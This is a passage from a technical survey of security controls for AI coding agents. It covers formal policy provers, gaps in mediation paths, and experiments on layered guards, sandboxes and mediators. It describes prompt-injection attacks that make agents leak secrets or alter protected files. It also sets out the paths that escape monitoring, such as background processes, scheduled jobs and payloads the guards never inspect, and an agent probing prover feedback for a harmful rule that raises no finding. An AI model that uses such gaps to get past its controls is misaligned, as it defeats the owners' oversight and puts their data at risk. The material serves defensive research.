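NVIDIA calls a proposal with no findings "provably safe under the model". This guarantee covers only what the model counts as a finding, and by the definitions in the table, at least two kinds of wider access produce none. The first is access to a new server for which the sandbox has no credential. An agent could send a secret file to such a server, since many servers accept uploads from anyone. The second is access to a new path on a server through a method the program may already use there. For example, if a program may already update one repository on a server, a rule that lets it update a second repository there adds no new method.

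OpenShell also returns the prover's findings to the agent when a reviewer rejects a proposal, so the agent can narrow its next one. This helps if the agent merely asked for too much, but an agent following planted instructions could use the same feedback to look for a harmful rule that produces no finding. OpenShell limits the damage somewhat, because an approved proposal can't open internal or private addresses unless a developer adds them explicitly, and it logs every automatic approval.

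NVIDIA's later product page describes a prover that checks permissions against boundaries the operator defines. An operator who lists the acceptable servers and paths could catch both kinds of access described above, if the boundary language can express them. The prover's four questions don't cover file access, the contents of a request or the harness's own rules, so an owner has to check those separately.

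### Tether's proofs about whole runs

OpenShell's prover and Cedar's analysis both cover one action at a time, while Tether's proofs cover sequences of any length. Tether's policy is written in Lean, and Tether runs that same definition as its monitor, so the owner doesn't need a separate model of the policy for the proof.

Tether's state consists of a label for the agent's context (roughly, what the agent has read so far), the agent's privilege level and the labels of files and servers. Each allowed action changes this state in a fixed way. The owner describes a bad state, and the claim to prove is

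for every sequence a₁, …, aₙ of allowed actions, the resulting state is not bad.

There are infinitely many such sequences, so the proof uses induction. One of the claims is that secret data never enters the agent's context. The confidentiality labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. If T is the label of the agent's context, the core of the argument is:

1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. This is an assumption.
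2. Only two actions can raise T: reading a file, and receiving a network response. The new T is the higher of the old T and the label of the source.
3. The policy refuses both actions if the source is Secret. If T was at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it therefore still is afterwards.

T can therefore never become Secret, however long the run lasts. The full proof must also show that labels follow the data, for instance that a copy of a secret file gets the Secret label.

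Sistla and colleagues proved seven such invariants for a policy of 24 rules:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context.
- Secret data goes only to local hosts, and Sensitive data only to local hosts and the application's own services.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- Once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't raise its privileges.
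- From that point it also can't change any protected file except caches.
- No data goes to a server on the blocklist.
- If the owner sets a list of approved hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services.

A language model writes the proofs, but Lean checks them, so the model's mistakes can't produce a false theorem. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a bad state. The search is limited, so it may find neither a proof nor such a sequence.

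A policy that refused every action would satisfy all seven invariants. They rule out certain gaps but don't show that the agent can do its job, which is what the recorded coding-agent runs tested. Sistla and colleagues also gave those runs to an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
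|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. In the two collections, 28.2% and 22.1% of runs require judging content, which no formal monitor can do. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks and set each task's labels and allow lists by hand or from its description. An owner with a new kind of task would therefore probably see more false alarms.

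None of the seven proofs depends on whether Tether's tracer works, so they would also have been correct for the early version that missed hard links.

### FAVA's permission graphs

Tether's owner has to write a policy and label the files. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to get this information from the task description and records of what the agent does. A language model extracts the files, actions, destinations and conditions, and a fixed program turns them into a permission graph. Its nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations. Each edge records that data flowed from one node to another, or that one step had to come before another. Labels such as "secret" spread along the edges unless a trusted function, such as one that redacts passwords, removes them.

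Before each action that has an effect, Z3 checks the graph. Let H[v, secret] mean that secret data reaches node v, and let A[v, send] mean that v may send data over the network. One rule is then

for every node v: ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send])

Suppose an agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, copies part of it into a status report and tries to upload the report. The edges make H true at the upload, and A must also be true because the upload needs permission to send. The rule forbids H and A together, so the constraints are unsatisfiable. This means that no safe set of permissions exists for the action, so FAVA blocks it and shows the path that the secret took. In the earlier query for gaps, by contrast, "unsatisfiable" meant that the policy was safe.

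Zhang and colleagues prove that this check is sound for a finite graph, meaning that any permissions it grants break none of the policy's rules on that graph. They note that the guarantee applies only once the evidence is in the graph, and that it doesn't cover indirect flows of information or facts that the language model failed to extract. It also assumes that every relevant action passes through FAVA's gateway and that nothing executes beyond the permissions granted.

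This limit is serious because a missing fact can lead the solver to permit an action that it should refuse. Labels in the graph can only add refusals, so omitting one can only make the solver more permissive. Tether assumes that data flowed whenever it might have, whereas FAVA's solver uses only edges that were observed or that the policy defines, and ignores those that the language model only inferred. In one test case, the extraction missed a repository's rules about testing and exports, and FAVA allowed an action that it should have blocked.

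The evaluation used 801 cases from four collections. The last column gives the score of a guard that simply blocks everything, calculated from the same counts:

| Collection | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions | Correct if everything is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
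| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Total | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On the first two collections, FAVA does no better than a guard that blocks everything. This is partly deliberate, because FAVA blocks an action if the extraction step marked the task as sensitive or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation. Most of the failures also come from extraction. For example, when a user quoted an offensive sentence, FAVA treated it as something the agent was going to say. The perfect score on the traces is weak evidence because the benchmark supplied the facts about each violation.

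The solver took a median of 0.845 milliseconds per check and at most 2.4 milliseconds. But 521 of the 607 checks involved graphs with only one or two nodes, and no graph had more than ten. An agent that works for hours would produce much larger graphs, and nobody has measured FAVA's speed on those. Extracting the first graph took 18.9 seconds on average.

### Checks that need no solver

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines how much of this machinery is necessary. Its system turns a written policy, such as an airline's policy on changing bookings, into rules it applies before each tool call. A language model extracts candidate rules, and an ordinary program then compares each one with the list of tools and their parameters.

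The extracted rules often can't work. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate users. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. Others referred to parameters that a tool doesn't have. A program can find these faults without a solver, because the tools and parameters form short lists. For the authentication rule, the program only has to check whether the rule blocks the tools that can satisfy its condition.

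Such checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of those for a retailer. A much larger language model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules read a parameter that didn't exist.

Other faults appear only in use, so Yu and colleagues replay the finished rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had no guard, and look for rules that would have blocked successful work. In development, this exposed a rule that blocked 95.9% of a tool's calls in successful runs. In the main evaluation, the worst rule blocked 83.3% of calls to a tool that the agent had called only six times. The replay is a useful screen, but it may miss real conflicts, since this rule fell below the 90% threshold for a warning.

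They tested the guard on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection:

| Test | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: state-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail: state-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| Banking: harmless tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |

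Some of the lost banking tasks are conflicts in the sense used here. The compiled policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or has paid before. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the guard blocks a payment the user wanted.

The checks show that a rule can operate, but not that it matches the meaning of the written policy. In a test with travel bookings, an attack wrote to the user's calendar because the compiled condition was weaker than the sentence it came from. The written policy can also have gaps. In eight of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent sent the payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allows.

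A formal method also isn't automatically more accurate than ordinary code. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three versions of the same authorization policy, written as logical rules for an automatic reasoner, as ordinary program code, and as instructions to a language model. All three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about combinations of tools, such as reading sensitive data and then using the network, made the results much worse. Twenty scenarios are few, but in this test the content of the rules mattered more than the method of applying them. The formal version adds the possibility of checking cases that nobody thought to test.

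### One policy file or the whole stack?

The obvious objection to all these tools is that an owner wants to know what the deployed stack allows, while the tools examine a policy file or an abstract graph. Each leaves something important outside its check:

| Tool | What it can establish | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's analysis | The policy permits no single request in a given set | The application submits every request and describes it correctly |
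| OpenShell's prover | A new rule adds none of four kinds of network access | The proxy applies the rules, and other kinds of access don't matter |
| Tether | No sequence of allowed actions reaches a bad state | The tracer reports every action, and the initial labels are right |
| FAVA | The permissions it grants break no rule on the graph | The graph contains every relevant flow |
| NOMOS | A rule can operate with the available tools | The rule means what the written policy means |

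A proof about one layer can still settle a question about a path, although the objection is right about what the proofs cover. A path's allow set is the intersection of its layers' allow sets, so it excludes anything that one layer blocks. If a solver proves that the proxy lets nothing through to a certain server, no rule in the harness can allow access to that server on any path through the proxy. The owner then needs to know only that the proxy works as modelled, that no other layer can switch it off, and that no path avoids it. But every layer on the path has to allow a required action, so a proof that the proxy permits the status report doesn't show that the report will arrive.

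Proofs about single layers also can't settle questions that depend on several layers. Suppose the harness denies its read tool access to a secret file, and the proxy allows connections only to the ingestion service. A solver can prove that no allowed use of the read tool opens the file, and that no allowed connection goes to another server. But the owner wants to know whether the secret can reach the ingestion service. With a model of both layers and the shell, the solver could show that a shell command can read the file and upload it there.

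In the notation for observation maps, the query for the whole stack is whether any effect e satisfies

F(e) ∧ ⋁ over paths π ( ⋀ over layers i on π ( Oᵢ(e) ∈ Vᵢ ) )

Here, Oᵢ(e) is what layer i observes of the effect, and Vᵢ is the set of observations it allows. If no effect satisfies this, the stack has no gaps under the model's assumptions. To write the query for a real stack, somebody would have to translate:

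- each layer's rules, including how it combines them and what it does when none applies
- each layer's observations, including which commands can have which effects
- the connections between observations, so that the solver knows when two layers are judging the same event
- the effect of each action on later ones, for example when the agent edits a settings file or copies a secret

The third translation, which is easy to overlook, is between different names for the same thing. One layer may identify a file by an alias and another by its real location, or one may identify a server by its name and another only by its numerical address. Sistla and colleagues handle the server problem by recording each network action under both the address and every name the program used for it, so that a false name can't hide the real destination.

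If an owner doesn't know how two observations are connected and leaves the connection out, the solver also includes combinations of command and server that can't occur, so it overestimates the allow set. An overestimate can support a proof that there are no gaps, but not that there are no conflicts.

The proof would also need assumptions that no policy file can confirm. The list of paths must be complete. The configurations must all come from the same moment, which is difficult when OpenShell can accept a new network rule during a run. Each layer must fail closed, or the model must include what happens when that layer fails. To prove there are no gaps, the owner could avoid assumptions about a model-based monitor by treating it as if it allowed everything.

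None of the agent tools above runs a query of this kind. PolyScope's combination of Android's file policies is probably the closest example, but those policies all cover the same operations on files, so they are much easier to combine than a command filter and a proxy. FAVA's graphs are too small for its solver times to show whether the larger query would be fast enough.

The translations could be wrong. Cedar's developers check for this with differential testing, sending the same generated requests to the Lean model and to the program customers use, then comparing the answers. An owner could test each layer of a stack the same way, using harmless requests and also varying the configuration. Unusual configurations matter most, as the empty-list bug in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime showed.

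## Which actions does no layer check?

A solver's proof about a stack covers only the paths in its model. If an action can take effect without passing any enforcement point, no rule in the stack can block it.

### Complete mediation

Computer security has had a requirement against unchecked paths since the early 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share and program. Anderson assumed that some of these users would be malicious, and proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with what its user is allowed to do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

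- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test.

Security engineers call the second condition complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If it reuses an earlier approval to save time, it must detect when the permission changes.

Anderson observed that many computers of the time checked what users' programs did but not what the operating system did on those users' behalf. An agent's harness plays a similar role to the operating system, because it opens files and connections for the agent.

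Some current products have documented exceptions of this kind. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, not set-up steps or servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard for connecting harnesses to tools. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a policy tool that checks tool calls as the agent declares them. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives both commands but no information about what the program does.

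### An inventory of 15 paths

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which actions a control checks. It starts from an inventory of 15 paths in nine families:

| Family | Path | How the action reaches its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | In-process tool | A tool runs in the harness's memory and changes nothing outside it |
| Inside the harness | Direct operation | The harness process itself opens a file or a connection |
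| Started processes | Subprocess | The harness starts a shell or another program and waits for it |
| Started processes | Background process | A started program keeps running after the tool call ends |
| Network | Direct connection | The harness or a subprocess contacts a server without calling a tool server |
| Network | Local intermediary | Code contacts a helper on the same machine, which acts or passes the request on |
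| Remote tool server | Web tool call | The harness calls a tool server over HTTP |
| Local tool server | Pipe tool call | The harness calls a tool server that it runs as a child process |
| Local tool server | Socket tool call | The harness calls a tool server over another local channel |
| Nested call | Wrapped call | A tool inside the harness calls a tool server |
| Delegation | Subagent | The harness gives the work to another agent |
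| Deferred execution | Scheduled job | The harness submits work to a scheduler or container service |
| Outside tool calls | Parsed output | The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call |
| Outside tool calls | Other protocol request | The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool call, such as a stored document |
| Outside tool calls | Reverse request | A tool server sends a request back to the harness |

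Subprocesses, background processes and scheduled jobs look alike but need different checks. A check on a tool call also covers a subprocess that ends with the call, but a background process can act later, when no new tool call triggers a check. A scheduled job is even harder to trace to the agent, because the program that runs it isn't a descendant of the harness process.

The researchers compiled the inventory by looking at how actions reach their effects in real harnesses. They and two language models proposed separate lists, reviewed each other's and agreed on a final version. This method is sensible, but it can't prove that no path is missing. An owner could start with the inventory and add anything specific to their stack, such as a host mediator and the services it can reach.

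Compiling such a list can change what a developer is willing to claim. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway built into the kernel of an experimental operating system. The paper's first version claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths. Son then rebuilt the test to list every reachable path from an agent to the system and found 59, of which the gateway mediated 43. Ten of the other 16 only read descriptive information or use no protected resource. The remaining six can store, fetch or send data, and Son withdrew the claim.

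The count of 43 checked paths out of 59 is a poor measure of how safe that system is. Ten of the 16 unchecked paths need no check, but any one of the other six might leave a gap.

### Eight placements

guardscope distinguishes eight arrangements by where they check actions and what else they block:

1. no control at all
2. a gateway between the harness and its web tool servers
3. a gateway for web tool servers, with direct network connections blocked
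4. a gateway for all tool servers, including local ones, with direct network connections blocked
5. the harness's own permission rules
6. the harness's permission rules plus a gateway for web tool servers
7. a policy engine inside the harness process
8. a control in the operating system's kernel

Toyoda and colleagues worked out what should happen to an action for each path and placement. An action is checked if it crosses an enforcement point. It is prevented if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections. Otherwise, it bypasses the control. Some results depend on how the owner connects the parts. For example, a gateway checks a wrapped call only if the tool sends that call through the gateway.

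The table leaves out the first placement, which every path bypasses. The three placements with checks inside the harness have identical results and share a column. A dash means the path bypasses the control.

| Path | Gateway for web tool servers | The same, direct connections blocked | Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | Checks inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
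| In-process tool | – | – | – | Checked | – |
| Direct operation | – | – | – | – | Checked |
| Subprocess | – | – | – | Checked | Checked |
| Background process | – | – | – | – | Checked |
| Direct connection | – | Prevented | Prevented | – | Checked |
| Local intermediary | – | – | – | – | Checked |
| Web tool call | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Pipe tool call | – | – | Checked | Checked | Checked |
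| Socket tool call | – | – | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Wrapped call | Depends | Depends | Depends | – | Checked |
| Subagent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Scheduled job | – | – | – | – | Depends |
| Parsed output | – | Depends | Depends | – | Checked |
| Other protocol request | Depends | Depends | Depends | – | Checked |
| Reverse request | – | – | – | – | Checked |

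Five paths bypass controls placed anywhere except the kernel: direct operations, background processes, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs and reverse requests. A kernel control can check 13 of the 15 paths in any deployment, but it has the least information about each action. It receives file paths and network addresses without the tool call or session they belong to, and these are mixed with events from unrelated programs.

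The entry for direct operations is probably too pessimistic for some harnesses. The inventory gives Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files as an example, but the read tool follows the permission rules, so the harness checks the tool call. It doesn't separately check the file operation that the tool then carries out.

Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products by placement, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways were the largest group, although there is only one of the 15 paths that a basic gateway is certain to check. A gateway is easier to install than a kernel control, which has to run on the same machine as the agent.

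### How guardscope measures coverage

guardscope first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions and compares the control's records with what the kernel observed. The match with the number of paths is a coincidence, as the actions use only four of them: web tool calls, pipe tool calls, direct operations and direct connections. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or access credentials.

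The harness replays the recorded actions without using a language model, so every control faces the same actions. A live agent might choose different actions each time or give up after a refusal, which would make the results hard to compare.

Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the policy must deny. The run goes ahead only if the control blocks the action and logs the block. Without this check, a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing anything would seem to have been bypassed.

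During the run, a separate sensor called Tracee records kernel events using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. guardscope matches the control's decisions to actions by identifiers attached to the requests. If an action never reaches the control, there is no decision to match, so guardscope finds the action in the kernel's record by its target, such as a particular file. It accepts a denial only if the kernel's record shows that the action didn't happen. If the sensor isn't running, guardscope labels the results as self-reported and unverified.

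*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain et al., 2026) examined 13 tools that record or analyse kernel events and concluded that most cannot guarantee intact and complete records. One reason is that a program may change a system call's argument after the tool has read it, a problem seccomp avoids by not reading file names. In Linux 6.14, 69% of system calls take at least one argument that can be changed this way. Sensors that read the arguments after the kernel has copied them are more resistant.

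This probably doesn't affect guardscope's results, since none of the actions it replays is an attempt to falsify the record. It matters more for an owner who wants to audit a possibly hostile agent with the same kind of sensor.

### What the runs found

Most of the runs used Pi, an agent harness, with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway. For the kernel, Toyoda and colleagues chose ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to enforce rules on agents' processes, files and connections.

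| Placement | Covered | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web tool servers | Web tool calls | Everything else |
| The same, direct connections blocked | Web tool calls checked, two connections prevented | Everything else |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | All seven tool calls checked, two connections prevented | The other six actions |
| Checks inside the harness | All seven tool calls checked | All eight other actions |
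| Kernel (ActPlane) | Seven of the eight other actions checked | All seven tool calls and one network message |

ActPlane missed eight of the 15 actions. Of the seven it checked, it allowed six and denied one, an attempt to start a process. The runs with OpenClaw, a second harness, gave the same counts as those with Pi, but only with the basic gateway.

Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed the matrix for the actions they tried. This is generous for the kernel, because the matrix lists tool calls as checked, but ActPlane checked none of the seven. They explain that the matrix shows the most a kernel control could check, while a particular control checks only the events its hooks cover. A hook is a place in the kernel where the control can examine an event. ActPlane's own promise is likewise limited to "every event delivered to a configured hook".

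An owner should therefore ask for the list of hooks before relying on a kernel control, and check that the control runs at all. ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they had to use a fixed kernel version for their test.

Eleven of the 15 paths have no measurements. For example, the matrix marks subprocesses as covered by checks inside the harness, but the processes in this test started directly from the harness, not through a tool call. Every entry marked "depends" is also untested.

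### Does another layer add coverage?

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds information for judging actions "but not coverage". They base this on the five paths that all of those controls miss. Let Cᵢ be the set of paths that placement i checks or prevents, and P the set of all 15. If the layers don't interfere with one another, the combination leaves unchecked

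U = P − (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

None of the sets below the kernel contains any of the five paths, so combining those sets doesn't cover them. An owner can't cover background processes by adding another gateway.

For other paths, the paper's own matrix contradicts its conclusion. Permission rules in the harness check in-process tools and subprocesses, which a gateway misses. Blocking direct connections prevents a path that the permission rules miss. Together they cover six paths, more than either does alone. The matrix also contains an error. In it, a gateway alone may check wrapped calls and other protocol requests, but these bypass the same gateway combined with permission rules. Adding rules to the harness wouldn't stop the gateway from checking these requests.

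A kernel control adds the most coverage. The only path it certainly misses is the in-process tool, which checks inside the harness cover. Toyoda and colleagues point this out and recommend combining kernel control with harness checks.

Their measurements support this more strongly than the matrix does. The harness checks covered only the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. The remaining action was a network message, and blocking direct connections prevented both direct network actions in the test. By these counts, a gateway for all tool servers, blocked direct connections and ActPlane would have covered all 15. Nobody has tested that combination, and the layers might interfere with each other.

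Another option is to give a low-level control more information. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a tool that has the kernel hold certain system calls until a language model has judged them. A proxy gives the model the address and content of web requests, including encrypted ones, but only the server and port for other connections that pass through it.

### Closing paths instead of listing them

An owner can also reduce the number of paths that need a check. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine, including its harness, tools and every process it starts. The agent can affect things outside the machine only through a few channels for files, network traffic and communication with the user. A monitor on the host controls these channels, so it doesn't need to know whether a request came from a tool call, a script or a background process.

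Several of guardscope's difficult paths are then no longer separate problems. For instance, a scheduled job inside the virtual machine still has to use the same channels when it runs. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, far less than the time a model takes to respond.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The agent has no other channel to the outside.
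- The host and the monitor work correctly, and no attacker controls them.
- The company that runs the model doesn't help the attacker.

The third assumption is there because Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the model as internal to the agent. They may trust that connection too much. In the Claude Cowork attack, the connection to Anthropic's API carried the user's files to the attacker's account, though Anthropic did nothing to help the attacker. An owner who copies this design should make sure the connection accepts only the agent's own credentials.

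This approach also leaves some effects unchecked, because the monitor checks the agent's request to an approved outside service but not what the service does next. The inventory of paths then has to continue through the service, or the owner has to count everything the service can do as a possible effect of the request.

### Checked and judged correctly

Complete mediation ensures that a control checks every action, but not that its decisions are correct. Hempel and colleagues call the first property confinement and the second authorization. They guarantee only confinement and evaluate authorization by experiment. On AgentDojo's prompt-injection tests, their monitor cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. In the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor checked the harmful action and allowed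 it.

The gateway in *Governed MCP* shows the same difference. Son tested it on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. Every call went through the gateway, which allowed seven of the dangerous calls and blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones.

The two properties therefore need separate measures. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines "mediation coverage" as the share of seven points in an agent's operation where a control can intervene. One of its three other safety metrics, the "threat foreclosure rate", is the share of attacks in a test collection that the control stops under a given policy. That rate depends on which attacks and policy the tester chose. guardscope measures only coverage, and Toyoda and colleagues say that a badly configured policy may still let a checked action through.

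ActPlane's evaluation shows how much depends on the rules. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as "run the tests before committing". For each rule, they generated three recorded runs that broke it and two that followed it. A language model translated the rules into ActPlane's policy language.

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three controls that examined tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The difference came mainly from violations inside scripts or other programs, where the forbidden action never appeared as a tool call. ActPlane still missed some violations because translated rules were too narrow. It also wrongly blocked 18 of the 76 runs that complied, in 17 cases because a rule was too broad. After the model revised the rules once using evidence from the failures, detection rose to 94.7% with the same hooks in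 the same places.

A control can't enforce a rule that depends on information it never receives, however well the rule is written. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 policies from 64 projects and found that ActPlane's hooks could enforce 607 of them, or 45%. Another 38% depend on what a file contains, which ActPlane doesn't inspect, and 17% concern things like the agent's reasoning or writing style, which the kernel can't check.

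## Can layers that each work as configured defeat one another?

Even when a guard layer receives every action and applies its rules correctly, another layer can undo its work. Telephone engineers call this kind of problem feature interaction and, according to *About Feature Interaction*, have recognised it as important since the early 1980s.

A telephone feature, such as call forwarding or voicemail, is an addition to the basic service. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example in which Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Bob's forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with his own, so when Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings. Call blocking checked the number it received, which was Bob's, and forwarding did what Bob wanted, but together they let Alice's call through.

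Different developers usually add features at different times and test them in isolation, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) explain in *Feature Interaction*. They also describe a formal way to define the fault. Let B be the basic service, F₁ and F₂ two features, and φ₁ and φ₂ the properties that the features should guarantee. The features interact if

B + F₁ satisfies φ₁, and B + F₂ satisfies φ₂, but B + F₁ + F₂ does not satisfy both.

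Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a stack of n layers has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more layers, or 57 for six layers. Some interactions are also intended. For example, if two phone features could handle a busy line and the phone company gives one priority, Zave considers it desirable that the other doesn't act.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents' tools. In its example, an agent moves a meeting that clashes with a private medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals what the appointment is for. The calendar and email tools both worked. Guards can interact in this way too. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that one layered defence may inadvertently weaken another.

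### An experiment with five configurations

In November 2026, Singh and Srinivasa measured how a guard on tool calls, a sandbox and a host mediator work together. Their coding agent does small jobs in a repository, such as writing release notes or uploading a summary. The attack tasks use prompt injection to try to make the agent disclose a secret or change a protected file. The agent runs on a small Gemma model, with about eight billion parameters, and gets ten steps per run.

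They compared five configurations:

1. No controls.
2. Guard only. The harness refuses tool calls that would write to protected files or contact any server except the approved ingestion service.
3. Sandbox only. The agent has no network access, and protected files are read-only.
4. Guard, sandbox and mediator. The mediator sends the requests that the guard approves.
5. The same, with a line check. The mediator also refuses any request that contains a complete line from the file of secrets.

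Singh and Srinivasa measured effects directly, because a log of blocked calls wouldn't show whether data got out by another route. Before each run they generated a new fake secret, started two local servers (the ingestion service and an unauthorised one) and recorded a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. They counted a run as harmful if either server received the secret, the unauthorised server received anything, or the agent added or changed a protected file. A harmless task succeeded if the final files met its conditions and, for an upload task, the ingestion service received a request.

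### Why the mediator restored both uploads and disclosures

The largest experiment had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Each task ran twice in every configuration, which makes 300 runs:

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs (of 36) | With a disclosure | With a protected file changed | Harmless runs that succeeded (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Guard only | 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
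| Sandbox only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| The same, with line check | 2 | 2 | 0 | 24 |

The sandbox alone had no harmful runs, but it also blocked all 12 harmless runs that needed to upload something. The mediator restored those uploads, along with as many disclosures as there were under the guard alone. The equation for alternative paths explains this. For uploads,

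stack = (guard ∩ sandbox) ∪ (guard ∩ mediator)

The sandbox lets no upload through, so the first part is empty. The mediator forwards whatever the guard approves, so the second part equals the guard's allow set. For uploads, then, the three layers together are exactly as strict as the guard alone. The guard checks only the destination, so it can't distinguish a useful report from a stolen secret sent to the same place.

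Protected files have no such second path, so the sandbox still helps there. Two runs changed a protected file under the guard alone, and none did under the guard and sandbox together.

Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", where the payload is the content a request carries. An owner who approves a server has decided where data may go, but still needs a rule for which data may go there. The mediator was necessary because the sandbox blocked useful work, but it applied an existing rule that had looked adequate while the sandbox was blocking everything.

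The line check, a simple payload rule, stopped two of the four disclosures without blocking any harmless task. The other two came from both runs of one task, in which the agent sent the secret in a form that no longer contained a complete line of the file. In a smaller experiment of 11 tasks and 110 runs, the same check had stopped every disclosure and allowed every harmless upload, so a team that tested only those tasks might have thought the problem was solved.

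Singh and Srinivasa tried a much broader rule in a separate experiment with 72 runs. Once the agent had read the file of secrets, the harness refused all further web requests and shell commands. They found no disclosures under this rule. However, in a harmless task that required the agent to check the file and then send public data, the harness also refused every upload and command the agent tried after reading the file. Both runs of this task ended when the agent ran out of steps.

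In the 72 runs, the original detector looked for the secret in a few specific forms and missed three disclosures that a later check found. Two of the three occurred under the guard alone, which raised the guard's count of harmful runs from two of six to four of six. So a measurement based on delivered data can still undercount disclosures if the agent transforms the data first.

### The same problem with SafeAgents and OpenShell

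The guard in those experiments was a short list of rules written for the study. To see whether a more capable guard would avoid the problem, Singh and Srinivasa replaced it with SafeAgents, which applies 131 checks to tool calls. SafeAgents blocks calls with serious findings, may send calls with milder findings to a language model judge, and allows calls with no findings. They used OpenShell as the sandbox.

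Six attack tasks and two harmless ones ran twice in each of five configurations, for 80 runs. In 12 attack runs, the judge failed to give a usable verdict. SafeAgents fails closed, so it blocked those calls, but Singh and Srinivasa left the runs unscored because a block caused by the judge's failure isn't evidence of good judgement. The table also shows how many attack runs would be harmful if every unscored run were counted as harmful.

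| Configuration | Harmful among scored attack runs | Harmful if all unscored runs were | Harmless runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, no mediator | 0 of 9 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 7 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The upper limits are probably too high, since SafeAgents blocked the calls on which the judge failed. But they leave too much uncertainty to rank SafeAgents alone against SafeAgents with OpenShell and a mediator. OpenShell alone had no harmful runs, so these tasks couldn't show whether adding SafeAgents to it reduces harm.

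The mediator again restored the useful uploads and delivered secrets, this time in both runs of one attack task. SafeAgents sent neither request to its judge, so a more reliable judge would not have stopped them.

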